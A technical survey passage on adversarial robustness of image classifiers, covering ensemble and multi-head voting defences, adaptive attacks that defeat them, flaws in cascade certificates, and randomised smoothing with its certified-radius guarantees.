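Hooda and colleagues tested D4, their detector of AI-generated images, with four networks that each use a different set of image frequencies. They distributed the frequencies so that no network received an unusually fragile set, because an attacker could otherwise focus on the weakest networks. They also trained each network adversarially. For comparison, they trained a single network of the same design on all the frequencies.

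The evaluation used six black-box attacks, each aimed at making 100 generated images pass as real. An attacker could submit 50,000 queries, which would cost roughly $50 to $75 on a commercial service, and could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 10.

| Attack | Success against one network | Success against four |
|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 93% | 28% |
| QEBA | 53% | 2% |
| Triangle | 51% | 0% |
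| HSJA | 11% | 3% |
| SignOPT | 10% | 8% |
| Boundary | 6% | 8% |

The strongest attack's success rate fell by more than two thirds, although the success rates of two weaker attacks hardly changed. An ensemble of three adversarially trained networks with different architectures, all using the full image, did much worse, with SurFree defeating it 91% of the time. That ensemble used pixels rather than frequencies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the inputs, but it suggests that different architectures alone provide little diversity.

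Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones, fell modestly in the main test, from 98% to 93%. It fell further in some harder tests, including from 98% to 78% for detectors trained on pictures of bedrooms and tested on faces from one image generator. The experiments compared only one network with four, so they do not show where the benefit levels off.

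*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) extends this approach by drawing some of the classifiers at random for each input. It trains each classifier on a different subset of the features and adds up the probabilities from those drawn.

In *More on Adversary Resistant Neural Networks*, the programmer Bram Cohen proposes separating the paths inside a single network. Nobody has tested the proposal. The simplest version divides the inputs into three groups, runs a separate small network on each group, and adds the three results to get the final output. Cohen expects this to reduce accuracy substantially, because no part of the network can combine evidence from different groups.

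A more elaborate version tries to avoid that drawback by dividing the input into six groups. A small network processes each of the 15 possible pairs of groups. A second layer has another 15 small networks, one for each way of splitting the six groups into three pairs. Each second-layer network therefore has access to the whole input, but through a different set of pairs. This is meant to prevent a change to the input from pushing all 15 results in the same direction. Cohen aims only to raise the number of things an attacker must control from about two to about ten.

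The simplest version, like other ways of separating inputs, would probably do little under the usual CIFAR-10 limit on how much each pixel value can change. It could help more against an attacker who can alter only a few inputs. Both versions also add scores instead of counting votes, so one badly fooled network could still dominate the total.

### Several heads on one backbone

The methods described so far use mostly separate networks. *NEO-KD* (2023) tries to make heads on a shared backbone fail differently. It trains networks with several exits, which are heads at different depths. Such networks usually save time by answering from an early exit when that is enough. An attack on one exit also lowers the accuracy of all the others, because they share layers.

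The method adds two kinds of training to ordinary adversarial training. The first trains each exit to give an attacked image the average answer that it and its neighbouring exits give to the clean version. The second is meant to make the exits' mistakes differ by dividing each image's wrong classes among them. With ten classes and three exits, each exit learns to spread its probability over the correct class and three wrong ones assigned to no other exit. The method redraws the allocation in each round of training so that no exit develops a permanent bias towards certain classes.

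On CIFAR-10 with three exits, the hardest reported attack used one perturbation to raise the average loss across all exits. Average accuracy across the exits was 44.20%, compared with 40.04% for adversarial training alone. Teaching every exit to copy the last one gave 39.71%, which fits the idea that a shared teacher makes exits fail together.

The exits in this experiment answered separately, and they were wrong on 58.3%, 54.6% and 54.5% of the attacked images. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would be wrong 58.7% of the time, more often than any single exit. Training improved the heads, but their error rates were still above one half, too high for Condorcet's theorem to favour a vote.

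*VoteAlign* (2026) uses three small heads to detect attacked images instead of classifying them. The heads share CLIP, a public image encoder whose parameters stay fixed. Two of them use features from the encoder's 4th, 8th and 12th blocks, and the third uses only the 12th. The system averages the three scores, and a separate classifier has to confirm any alarm. The heads have only about 200,000 parameters in total, so they add almost no computation to what the encoder already needs. They have separate weights, but all three use the 12th block's features, so a perturbation that makes those features look normal would affect every head.

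### Many models with nearly equal accuracy

Diversity may also be available without special training. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Hsu, Chen and colleagues, studies Rashomon sets, each of which contains all the models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best one. For small decision trees on six tables of personal and financial data, these sets contained about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees.

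On any set of attacked inputs, the error rates of two models can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they give different answers. If an attack fools the best tree every time and another tree disagrees with it on only 10% of the attacked inputs, the second tree is wrong at least 90% of the time. Protection therefore requires disagreement, but with more than two classes disagreement does not guarantee protection, because both answers can be wrong.

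Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree on each dataset, changing each input value by up to 0.1, and tested the other trees on the same altered inputs. They used clean data to measure how much each tree differed from the best one, which a defender can do before any attack. Trees that differed more tended to resist the attack better, with a rank correlation that was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. Individual trees were still very fragile. In a separate test on three datasets, flipping one yes-or-no feature per example cut the accuracy of every tree but one by at least 60 points.

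Attacking several trees at once damaged the average tree more than attacking only the best tree did, but it damaged the best tree less.

The researchers also asked how many models a defender needs to keep. They chose groups of trees that spanned the range of predictions in the Rashomon set, attacked the best tree by flipping one feature, and recorded the accuracy of the most resistant tree in each group. The gains levelled off at about 4 trees on a loan dataset, 7 on a dataset of criminal reoffending and 12 on a diabetes dataset. Tests with small neural networks on three simple datasets gave similar results. On one dataset, two networks were enough for a large improvement, even though the attack could change each value by half its range.

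These numbers are much smaller than the head counts for a majority vote because the defender here needs only one model that survives the attack, and can choose it after seeing which models fail. A majority vote must work without that knowledge and needs more than half of its members to survive. For example, a group in which only one tree in twelve resists each attack would do very well by the first measure but fail as a majority vote.

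Keeping more models also weakens privacy if outsiders can see them, because each additional tree makes the training data easier to reconstruct. Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that the reconstruction error may fall by at most 35% from a baseline. Under that rule, a defender could release 120 trees for the diabetes data but only 2 for the reoffending data.

Their experiment with images comes closest to a vote among heads. It used ten models that each predict named concepts from a photograph and then infer the animal from those concepts. All ten share one frozen backbone, and small added modules lead them to use different evidence. The researchers attacked each model in turn with ten steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255 and tested all ten on the altered images.

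| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All ten, on clean images | 97.27% |
| The attacked model | 43.95% |
| The other nine, on the same altered images | 61.68% |

The attack thus fooled the target 56% of the time and each of the other models 38% of the time on average. Both figures include the few errors that the models make on clean images. A majority vote of the nine other models would be wrong on 23% of the altered images if the models failed independently, and on 38% if the same images fooled all nine. The average fooling rate alone allows a majority error rate anywhere from 0% to 69%, so finding the actual rate requires counting how many models are wrong on each image. Even if heads failed independently, a fooling rate of 38% would require 493 of them to reduce the majority's error rate to one in a million.

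A determined attacker would probably exceed the 38%. Undefended networks usually lose almost all their accuracy at 8/255, but the attacked models here kept 44%, which suggests that ten steps did not find the worst perturbations. The attack also targeted one model's output, not the backbone. An attack on the shared features, like the one Pulfer and colleagues ran on DINOv2, could fool all ten models at once, even if each model uses very different evidence from the backbone.

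## Experiments in which the attacker knows how the vote works

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed adaptive attacks against three systems that each combine several weak defences. For each image, they searched for the smallest distortion that would defeat the whole system. They measured distortion as the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

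### Combinations of weak defences

The system closest to a majority vote was an ensemble that Abbasi and Gagné had designed. For the ten digits of MNIST, it has one generalist that can output any digit and 20 specialists, two for each digit, that can output only some. One of the two covers the digits that a network most often confuses with that digit under attack, and the other covers all the rest.

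Every digit falls into exactly one group of each pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can output it. Those 11 classifiers are the smallest possible majority of the 21. If all 11 agree on a digit, the system outputs it. Otherwise all 21 classifiers vote, and the system can reject an answer with too few votes as a likely attack. No digit can win a majority in this second vote, because at least one of the 11 classifiers that can output it chose a different digit.

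He and colleagues picked a random wrong digit $y^*$ for each image $x$ and looked for an altered image $x'$ that minimised

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 + c\sum_{j} J\big(F_j(x'),\,y^*\big).$$

The sum covers the 11 classifiers $F_j$ that can output $y^*$. The penalty $J$ pushes each of them towards $y^*$, and $c$ sets the weight of the penalties relative to the size of the change. The attack succeeded on every image, with all 11 classifiers in agreement. The average distortion was 2.50, compared with 1.38 for a single MNIST classifier, an increase of 81.2%.

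Spread evenly over the image, the larger distortion changes each pixel by about 9% of the brightness range instead of 5%. In the linear model, fooling 11 of the defender's 21 classifiers takes 3.32 times the distortion needed to fool one, if their weights are orthogonal. The measured factor is 1.81, which the model gives for only 3.3 orthogonal classifiers, or for 11 whose weights have a pairwise cosine of about 0.24.

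Even the 81.2% figure probably overstates the ensemble's advantage. The attack on the single classifier seems to have needed only to cause any wrong answer, while the attack on the ensemble had to produce a particular wrong digit, which is usually harder. For the 33 images whose target was a digit commonly confused with the true one, the attack on the ensemble had an average distortion of 1.86, 35% more than for the single classifier.

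Feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi, runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It raises an alarm if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Xu, Evans and Qi reported 99.74% detection accuracy on MNIST against attackers who did not know about the defence. Warren He and colleagues, who did know about it, evaded it on every image. On MNIST this took a distortion of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took 0.601, compared with 0.945.

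The CIFAR-10 result looks paradoxical, since an image that evades the combined test should nearly always fool the reduced-colour copy too. The attack on colour reduction was probably far from optimal. Rounding pixel values to a few levels makes the classifier's output flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and an attacker cannot use it to choose how to change the image, a simple case of gradient masking. He and colleagues followed the gradient of the classifier without rounding and checked along the way whether the image also fooled the classifier with rounding.

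The third system combined three separately designed detectors of attacked CIFAR-10 images and rejected an image if any one of them raised an alarm. The distortion needed for a successful attack rose only from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18. At each step, the attackers reduced whichever of the three alarm scores was highest, and so lowered all of them together. Transfer tests would have made the protection look much stronger. Images built to evade the detector by Feinman and colleagues evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. If those successes were independent, about 4% of the images would have evaded all three.

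### Heads at every depth of one network

A more ambitious design puts heads throughout a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started with networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs. They copied each CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, added random noise, shifts and colour changes, enlarged the copies to the same size and stacked them into one input. They then trained a linear head on the features at each layer, leaving the backbone unchanged.

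Their case for this design rests on two experiments with ResNet152, a standard deep network, at the usual budget of 8/255. First, they attacked the final output on 128 CIFAR-10 images. The accuracy of the heads on most earlier layers fell only slightly, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the very last layers. Then they attacked the heads at five different depths, one at a time. The attacked head's accuracy always fell to zero, but the damage stayed mostly in nearby layers, so an attack on the early, middle or late layers left the other two parts of the network largely unaffected.

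This is evidence that the heads can fail separately. But heads that fail together in three blocks offer much less protection than the same number of independent heads, because fooling two blocks may be enough for a majority. Each attack also targeted a single head, so the experiments measured transfer between heads and could not show whether one perturbation might fool all the blocks at once.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the heads with a rule they call CrossMax, designed to stop one overconfident head from deciding the result:

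1. From each head's scores, subtract that head's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any head now gives that class.
3. Take the median of each class's scores and output the class with the highest median.

Here is the rule applied to five heads and three classes.

| Head | Cat | Dog | Frog | Cat after step 2 | Dog after step 2 | Frog after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
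| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 1 | −12 | 0 | −11 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Average | 4.8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | | | |
| Median | | | | 0 | −2 | −3 |

Averaging the raw scores gives "dog", because head 4 gives it such a high score. CrossMax gives "cat".

A majority vote also gives "cat". Step 1 always sets each head's top-scoring class to zero. If more than half of the heads score the same class highest, its median is zero, and every other class has a negative median unless there are exact ties. CrossMax with a median therefore outputs the majority class whenever there is one.

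Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined heads at different depths, which are not equally accurate, by taking each class's third-highest score instead of the median. This makes the rule less like majority voting. Under the published rule, any class that at least three heads choose gets the top score of zero, so three fooled heads can tie with forty correct ones.

Under AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, a ResNet152 with the stacked input and only its ordinary output scored 41.44% on CIFAR-10. Adding the heads at other layers raised this to 53.12%, and combining three such networks raised it to 71.88%, close to the leaderboard's best score at the time, 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the three networks scored 48.16%, compared with 42.67% for the best earlier defence. None of these networks was adversarially trained. The CIFAR-10 results came from only 128 images,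 so the 71.88% has a standard error of about four points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten separate networks in several ways and attacked them at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with step 1 and the median, and adding step 2 raised it to 22%. Step 2 can't change the answer when more than half of the networks agree, so either the networks were split among several classes on many of the attacked images, or step 2 had made the attack worse at finding perturbations. The second possibility is a reason for caution, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought it very unlikely that CrossMax was masking gradients.

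### Attacking an average instead

In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published an evaluation of the defence. They found severe gradient masking, which they traced to the defence's randomness and the way it combines the heads.

The table shows how the combining rule can give an attack misleading gradients. For the four heads that choose "cat", step 1 subtracts the cat score from itself. The result stays at exactly zero when the image changes slightly, so the attacker can't use the gradient to lower the median for "cat". The median for "dog" is head 1's −2, so its gradient depends only on head 1. Once an attack has raised that value above −1, head 2 sets the median and the gradient depends on head 2 instead. A step that makes progress against one head can undo progress against the other.

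The random noise also makes the gradient from a single run unreliable, because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the perturbation budget. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws.

Zhang and colleagues got around CrossMax by replacing it with a plain average of the heads' scores, attacking that version, and giving the resulting images to the unmodified defence. Every head contributes to the average's gradient, so the attack pushes all the heads towards a wrong answer together. If nearly all of them choose "dog", CrossMax outputs "dog" as well.

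This attack reduced robust accuracy from 61.8% to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to about 14% on CIFAR-100. The first published version had reported values near zero because of a programming error, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the code kept the image within 8 brightness levels of its starting point, but from the second round on, that starting point was the previous round's altered image instead of the original. The total change reached about 16 levels after two rounds and 31 after four, and could reach 160 after twenty. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

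The defence still has some robustness according to the corrected figures, which is notable for a method that doesn't depend on adversarial training. But the figures are far below the original claims, and an adversarially trained network does much better on CIFAR-10.

Fort also objected that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a quick public demonstration of the method. Fort attacked a stronger version, with heads on all 54 layers of ResNet152, and kept the attack within the 8/255 limit. That version's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was above 20%, which Fort calls a preliminary result. This is better than 14%, but if the true figure is close to 20%, it is less than half of what the paper had reported.

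A second objection is that if an alteration changes what people see, the network's answer is arguably not a mistake. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two altered images and a short list of possible classes. Most people labelled a picture of a house "road" and a picture of the sea "mountain", as the network had. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but two chosen images cannot show how often alterations change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this happens in about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images, which would be too few to explain most of the lost accuracy.

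### Choosing a model at random

Gradients can also mislead an attacker when a defence picks one of its models at random for each image. The 2020 paper *Randomization matters* proposed such a defence with two models, the first trained with ordinary adversarial training and the second trained to classify the images that fool the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the second model had almost no protection against attacks aimed directly at it.

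The attacks in the earlier tests followed the gradient of the average loss, with each model weighted by its probability of being selected. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers, each step of this attack targets an imaginary classifier whose weights are a blend of the real ones. Suppose two models have perpendicular weight vectors, an image lies 0.8 from each model's boundary, and the attacker may move the image a distance of 1. Moving it straight towards either boundary fools that model. Following the blended gradient moves it only about 0.71 towards each boundary and fools neither.

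Their own attack, ARC, deals with the models one at a time:

1. Start with the model that the defence uses most often, and estimate the direction and distance to its nearest decision boundary.
2. Add enough movement in that direction to fool the model, then scale the total change back to the allowed size.
3. Keep the new change only if it does not raise the ensemble's average accuracy.
4. Repeat for the next model, and go through the whole list several times.

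The results for two small networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were as follows.

| Defence | Projected gradient descent | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 45.66% | 42.36% |
| Random choice between two networks | 61.10% | 40.71% |

Under the older attack, the second network seemed to add more than 15 points. Under ARC, the pair was less robust than the single network, by 1.65 points when ARC is used on both and by about 5 points in the paper's comparison, which uses the weaker attack on the single network. With ARC used on both, the pair also lost 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the pair was 3 points ahead. The claim that the second network reduces robustness is therefore less general than the claim that most of its apparent benefit disappears under ARC.

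More computation didn't correct the error. Starting the older attack from ten random points and keeping the result with the highest average loss raised the ensemble's measured robustness on CIFAR-10 to 62.95%, because the perturbation with the highest average loss is not always the one that fools the most models.

### How optimisation changes the fooling rate

Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked three networks trained with DVERGE, one of the diversity methods that Deng and Mu later compared. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the images built against another network, but none of those built against itself. From these rates alone, a defender would expect a majority vote to work well. An attack on one network would defeat the vote only if it also fooled at least one of the other two. Since it fools each of them about 13% of the time, the vote would fail on at most about 26% of images,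 whether or not the failures are independent.

ARC reduced the average accuracy of the three networks to 14.88% when it attacked them all together at 8/255. The experiment used random selection, not voting, but a majority vote on the same altered images could be right on at most 22% of them, because it needs at least two of the three networks to be right.

Both tests used the same networks, but changing the attack raised the average fooling rate from 42% of answers, including the target's own failures, to 85%. A defender who measures $p$ and the error correlation $\rho$ using attacks on one head at a time therefore calculates the number of heads needed against an attacker who ignores the other heads.

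A joint attack can defeat the vote without raising the correlation $\rho$. If it fools every head on every image, $p$ is one and the vote always fails, but $\rho$ cannot be calculated because the errors do not vary. A low correlation measured under weaker attacks can therefore be misleading.

Other ensembles show the same gap between ordinary and adaptive attacks. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) studied ensembles trained so that adversarial examples would not transfer between their networks, and found that the best existing attacks made these ensembles look much more robust than they were. Their attack adjusts how much weight each network's gradient gets, and they tested it on ensembles that average probabilities, add raw scores or vote. Most of the defences had close to zero robust accuracy against it, even when the perturbations were small.

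### Voters that are robust on their own

Most of these failures involved voters that an attacker could easily fool individually. Fooling several such voters at once may be harder than fooling one, but it is still possible within the usual budget. The failures are much weaker evidence about voters that each withstand most direct attacks.

Dbouk and Shanbhag tested up to eight networks, each adversarially trained from a different random starting point. Each network had a robust accuracy of about 62% against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Choosing among them at random improved robustness, and the improvement grew with the number of networks, but it was less than three percentage points with eight. ARC was still the stronger attack, but its advantage over the older one was fairly small.

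A single network of this kind fails on about 38% of attacked images. With eight networks the average failure rate was still above 35%, so the extra networks prevented fewer than one in twelve of the errors that the attack would otherwise have caused. For most of the images on which one network can be made to fail, the same perturbation must also make most of the others fail. Different random starting points evidently provide little diversity once every network has learned to resist the same attack.

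A majority vote might do better or worse than random selection on the same images, depending on how many of the images fool more than half of the networks. The best voting ensemble in the experiment by Devvrit and colleagues beat its strongest member by about two points. Both experiments suggest a small benefit from combining robust models. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommend comparing any new way of training ensembles with a set of independently trained robust networks.

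## Guarantees for individual inputs

Attack tests give only an upper limit on a vote's robustness. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the prediction on a particular input, so it also covers attacks not yet invented.

If a majority of heads have certificates for the same label on an input, the vote is certified for that label too. Suppose three of five heads each have a certificate that they label an image "cat" under every perturbation up to some size. An attacker who stays within that size cannot change those three votes, so "cat" keeps its majority. Theorem 2.35 of *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* states this rule for any odd number of models. The rule does not require the heads to be independent, because the three votes are fixed however the other two heads behave.

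However, counting certificates can miss a robust vote. Suppose that each of three heads has one perturbation that fools it, and that no perturbation fools two of them. The majority is always right, but no head has a certificate, so the count cannot show that the vote is robust. The main reason to expect a vote to work is that different perturbations fool different heads, and the count does not take this into account.

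### Joint robustness of several models

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, define joint robustness on an image for three ways of combining answers:

- An ensemble is unanimity-robust if no allowed perturbation makes all the models choose the same wrong class.
- It is majority-robust if no allowed perturbation makes more than half of them choose the same wrong class.
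- It is averaging-robust if no allowed perturbation gives a wrong class the highest average score.

The unanimity and majority definitions rule out wrong answers but not refusals.

One certified model is enough to prove unanimity-robustness, while majority-robustness needs certificates for more than half of the models. For averaging, Jonas and Evans treated the whole ensemble as one large network with an averaging last layer. They then used Wong and Kolter's method to bound the scores that an allowed perturbation can produce. Every image the method certifies is robust, though it sometimes fails to certify a robust image.

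A certificate for the average score also proves unanimity-robustness. If "cat" has a higher average score than "dog", at least one model must score "cat" above "dog", so the models cannot all answer "dog". The certificate does not prove that a majority of the models are correct, because one model's very high score for "cat" can outweigh several models' preference for "dog".

Jonas and Evans trained specialist models on MNIST. In one ensemble of five, each model learned to resist attacks on only two of the ten digits. The table shows the highest share of test images they could certify when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 10% of the brightness range.

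| Models | Averaging | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| One, trained on all digits | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Two | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Five | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| Ten | 85.6% | 85.4% |

Almost no images could be certified for a majority vote of five models, because only one of the five had been trained to resist attacks on any given digit and a majority needs three. The specialist for 0 and 5 was certified on 88.0% of the images of those digits, but on only 16.7% of the whole test set. Specialists therefore suit a unanimity rule, although the ten-model version also gave no answer for 9.7% of unaltered images.

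These networks had only five layers. Jonas and Evans also tried an exact method, which finds the smallest successful perturbation, but it was practical only for networks of two or three layers.

### Why a cascade's certificates are unsound

A defender might try to avoid needing a majority by using whichever model has a certificate for the image. Wong and colleagues built such systems, called cascades, in 2018. A cascade runs its models in a fixed order and gives the answer of the first one that has a certificate. If no model has one, it gives the last model's answer. The cascade counts as certified for an image whenever any of its models does.

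Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a small perturbation can change a cascade's answer even when every model's certificate is valid. Suppose model A labels an image "dog" without a certificate, and model B, next in order, labels it "cat" with one. The cascade answers "cat" and counts as certified. A small perturbation may move the image to a point where model A has a certificate for "dog", and the cascade then answers "dog". Both certificates are correct, but neither covers the choice of which model answers, which also depends on the image.

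Mangal and colleagues turned the proof into an attack and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had published. The attack searches for a perturbation under which the earlier models lose their certificates and a later one certifies a wrong class, or under which no model has a certificate and the last one is wrong. On MNIST, a cascade of six networks gave correct and supposedly certified answers on 96.33% of images (rounded up to 97% in the paper's abstract), but its accuracy under attack was 11.17%. The best of the six networks, used alone, had valid certificates for 95.54% of images.

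The attack succeeded much less often on CIFAR-10. In seven tests, it found a counterexample for between 3% and 18% of the images with claimed certificates.

The same paper gives a voting rule that is sound. Let $c_A$ be the number of certified votes for the winning class, $c_j$ the number of certified votes for another class $j$, and $u$ the number of uncertified votes for any class. The vote is certified if, for every other class $j$,

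$$c_A > u + c_j.$$

Certified votes cannot change within the radius, so a winner that meets the rule stays ahead even if all the uncertified votes go to one rival. The rule can also certify a winner that has only a plurality. If three of seven heads have certificates for "cat", one each for "dog", "deer" and "frog", and the seventh has no certificate, then "cat" is safe within the radius because no rival can get more than two votes.

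The gain from voting depends on how the heads' certificates overlap. In an example by Mangal and colleagues, three models each have correct certificates for 50 of 100 images, and exactly two models cover each of the first 75. The vote is therefore certified on 75% of the images. In general, if each of $k$ heads has correct certificates for a share $c$ of images, a majority can cover at most $2kc/(k+1)$ of them. This best case for the defender follows from the same arithmetic as Bax's worst case.

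Real models fell far short of this limit. Mangal and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. At 8/255, the best single network was certified on 21.04% of images and the vote on 20.44%. At 2/255, the figures were 46.43% and 43.48%. These networks were too similar for a vote to add anything. The six networks in the MNIST cascade were too different, because Wong and colleagues had trained each later network only on images that the earlier ones could not certify. Their vote was certified on just 0.01% of images.

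### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing takes a vote within a single network. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh noise to each, and outputs the class that the network predicts most often. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, formally requires independent draws from the same distribution, so the votes on any fixed image are independent by construction. Even an attacker with every parameter of the network does not know the noise.

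Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives the winning class to a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the winner stays the same under every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A share of 84% gives a radius of $\sigma$, and 97.7% gives $2\sigma$. With two classes, the proof works as follows:

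1. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, without changing the cloud's shape.
2. Consider every classifier that chooses the winning class with probability $p_A$ on the original cloud. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics shows which of them does so least often on the shifted cloud. It is a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.
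3. For that classifier, the original centre lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the boundary. The perturbation reduces this distance by $\lVert\delta\rVert$, so the winning class now has probability $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big)$.
4. This probability is above one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

With more than two classes, the winner still has over half of the probability, so it still wins. The theorem holds for any network, whatever its size or design. Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ alone, because the network might behave exactly like the linear classifier in step 2.

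### What more samples add

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the defender first classifies a small batch of noisy copies of the input, typically 100, to find the likely winning class. The defender then classifies a fresh batch, typically 100,000, to compute a lower confidence limit on that class's share, which replaces $p_A$ in the formula. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure issues no certificate.

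Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label, and the defender wants 99.9% confidence. The lower limit is the value of $p$ at which a unanimous result would have a probability of only 0.001:

$$p^{100{,}000}=0.001, \qquad p = 0.99993, \qquad R = 3.81\,\sigma.$$

No image can get a larger radius with that many copies and that confidence level. The next table compares unanimous votes with votes in which 90% of the copies agree.

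| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.46\,\sigma$ | $1.11\,\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\,\sigma$ | $1.23\,\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\,\sigma$ | $1.26\,\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\,\sigma$ | $1.28\,\sigma$ |

Using more noisy copies makes the estimate of $p_A$ more precise but does not change $p_A$. If the network classifies 90% of noisy copies correctly, the radius cannot exceed $1.28\sigma$, however many are used. By contrast, adding independent heads keeps lowering the probability of a wrong majority, as long as each head is fooled less than half the time.

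In return, smoothing's guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius at once. It also took about 100,000 independent heads to cover every allowed CIFAR-10 perturbation at a fooling rate of 0.3, but that figure holds only if no perturbation fools any head more often than that, which can't be tested. Smoothing relies instead on the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning class, which the defender can measure on each image.

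An unlucky draw of noise can still produce a radius that is too large, which at 99.9% confidence could happen for up to one image in a thousand. Reducing this rate to one in a million lowers the radius for a unanimous vote only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$. The system's answers also come from samples, so a small vote can pick the wrong class when an attack brings the winner's share close to one half. Hoeffding's inequality limits this risk, and its independence assumption holds here. If the correct class still has a true share of 60%, a vote of 1,000 copies has at most a two-in-a-billion chance of losing its correct majority.

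### Why several models help

Since extra copies cannot raise $p_A$, a defender who wants a larger radius needs a model whose predictions are more consistent under noise. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, do this by averaging the scores of several networks on each noisy copy. Each copy still contributes one vote.

Their explanation concerns the margin, the winning class's score minus a rival's. Noise makes the margin vary from copy to copy, and a copy votes for the rival when the margin falls below zero. Averaging $k$ similar networks leaves the mean margin unchanged but multiplies its variance by

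$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k},$$

where $\zeta$ is the correlation between the networks' margins. This factor is one divided by the effective number of heads, with $\zeta$ in place of the error correlation, and it levels off at $\zeta$. But correlation between the networks only limits the gain. It cannot invalidate the certificate, because the proof depends on the noise alone.

Suppose there are two classes, the margin follows a normal distribution and $\zeta$ is 0.5. The radius is then proportional to the mean margin divided by its standard deviation. Three networks increase it by 22%, five by 29%, ten by 35%, and an unlimited number by 41%. The experiments showed the same pattern, with three to five networks providing most of the improvement.

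Horváth and colleagues compared two ways of applying extra computation to one example image. Using 50 networks instead of one increased the expected radius by 191%, while giving one network 50 times as many noisy copies of the image increased it by 28%.

On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, averaging ten networks that differed only in their random seeds raised the average certified radius from 0.535 for a single network to 0.648. The share of images certified at a radius of 1 rose from 22.0% to 29.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 65.8% to 69.0%. These networks had ordinary training on noisy images. For networks trained to resist attacks on the smoothed classifier, averaging ten raised the average radius by only 3%, from 0.707 to 0.730.

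### Five heads on one backbone

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On Multi-Head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, replace the separate networks with five heads on a shared backbone and average the heads' scores. Their training method, SPACTE, is intended to keep the heads different in two ways. First, a penalty pushes the heads' parameters towards orthogonality. Second, each head's losses determine how much weight each training image gets when training the next head, and the last head's losses determine the weights for the first. An image gets full weight if the average loss over several noisy copies of it is low, and less weight if that loss is high.

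The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with $\sigma = 1$ and training on noisy images.

| Classifier | Average radius | Certified at radius 1 | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.532 | 22.0% | 17.3 s |
| Five networks | 0.601 | 24.4% | 91.3 s |
| Five heads, SPACTE | 0.656 | 27.8% | 30.3 s |

The five heads did better than five separate ordinary networks in a third of the time. Most of that advantage came from the training method, because five separate networks trained with SPACTE reached an average radius of 0.675. Sharing the backbone therefore reduced robustness only slightly. At the lower noise level of $\sigma = 0.25$, the heads barely outperformed five ordinary networks (0.537 against 0.530).

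These heads are much larger than the one-layer heads described earlier. The computation figures imply that each one needs about a third as much computation as a complete network, so a hundred of them would need a lot of computation. The experiment also used only 500 test images, so the certified accuracy of 28% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

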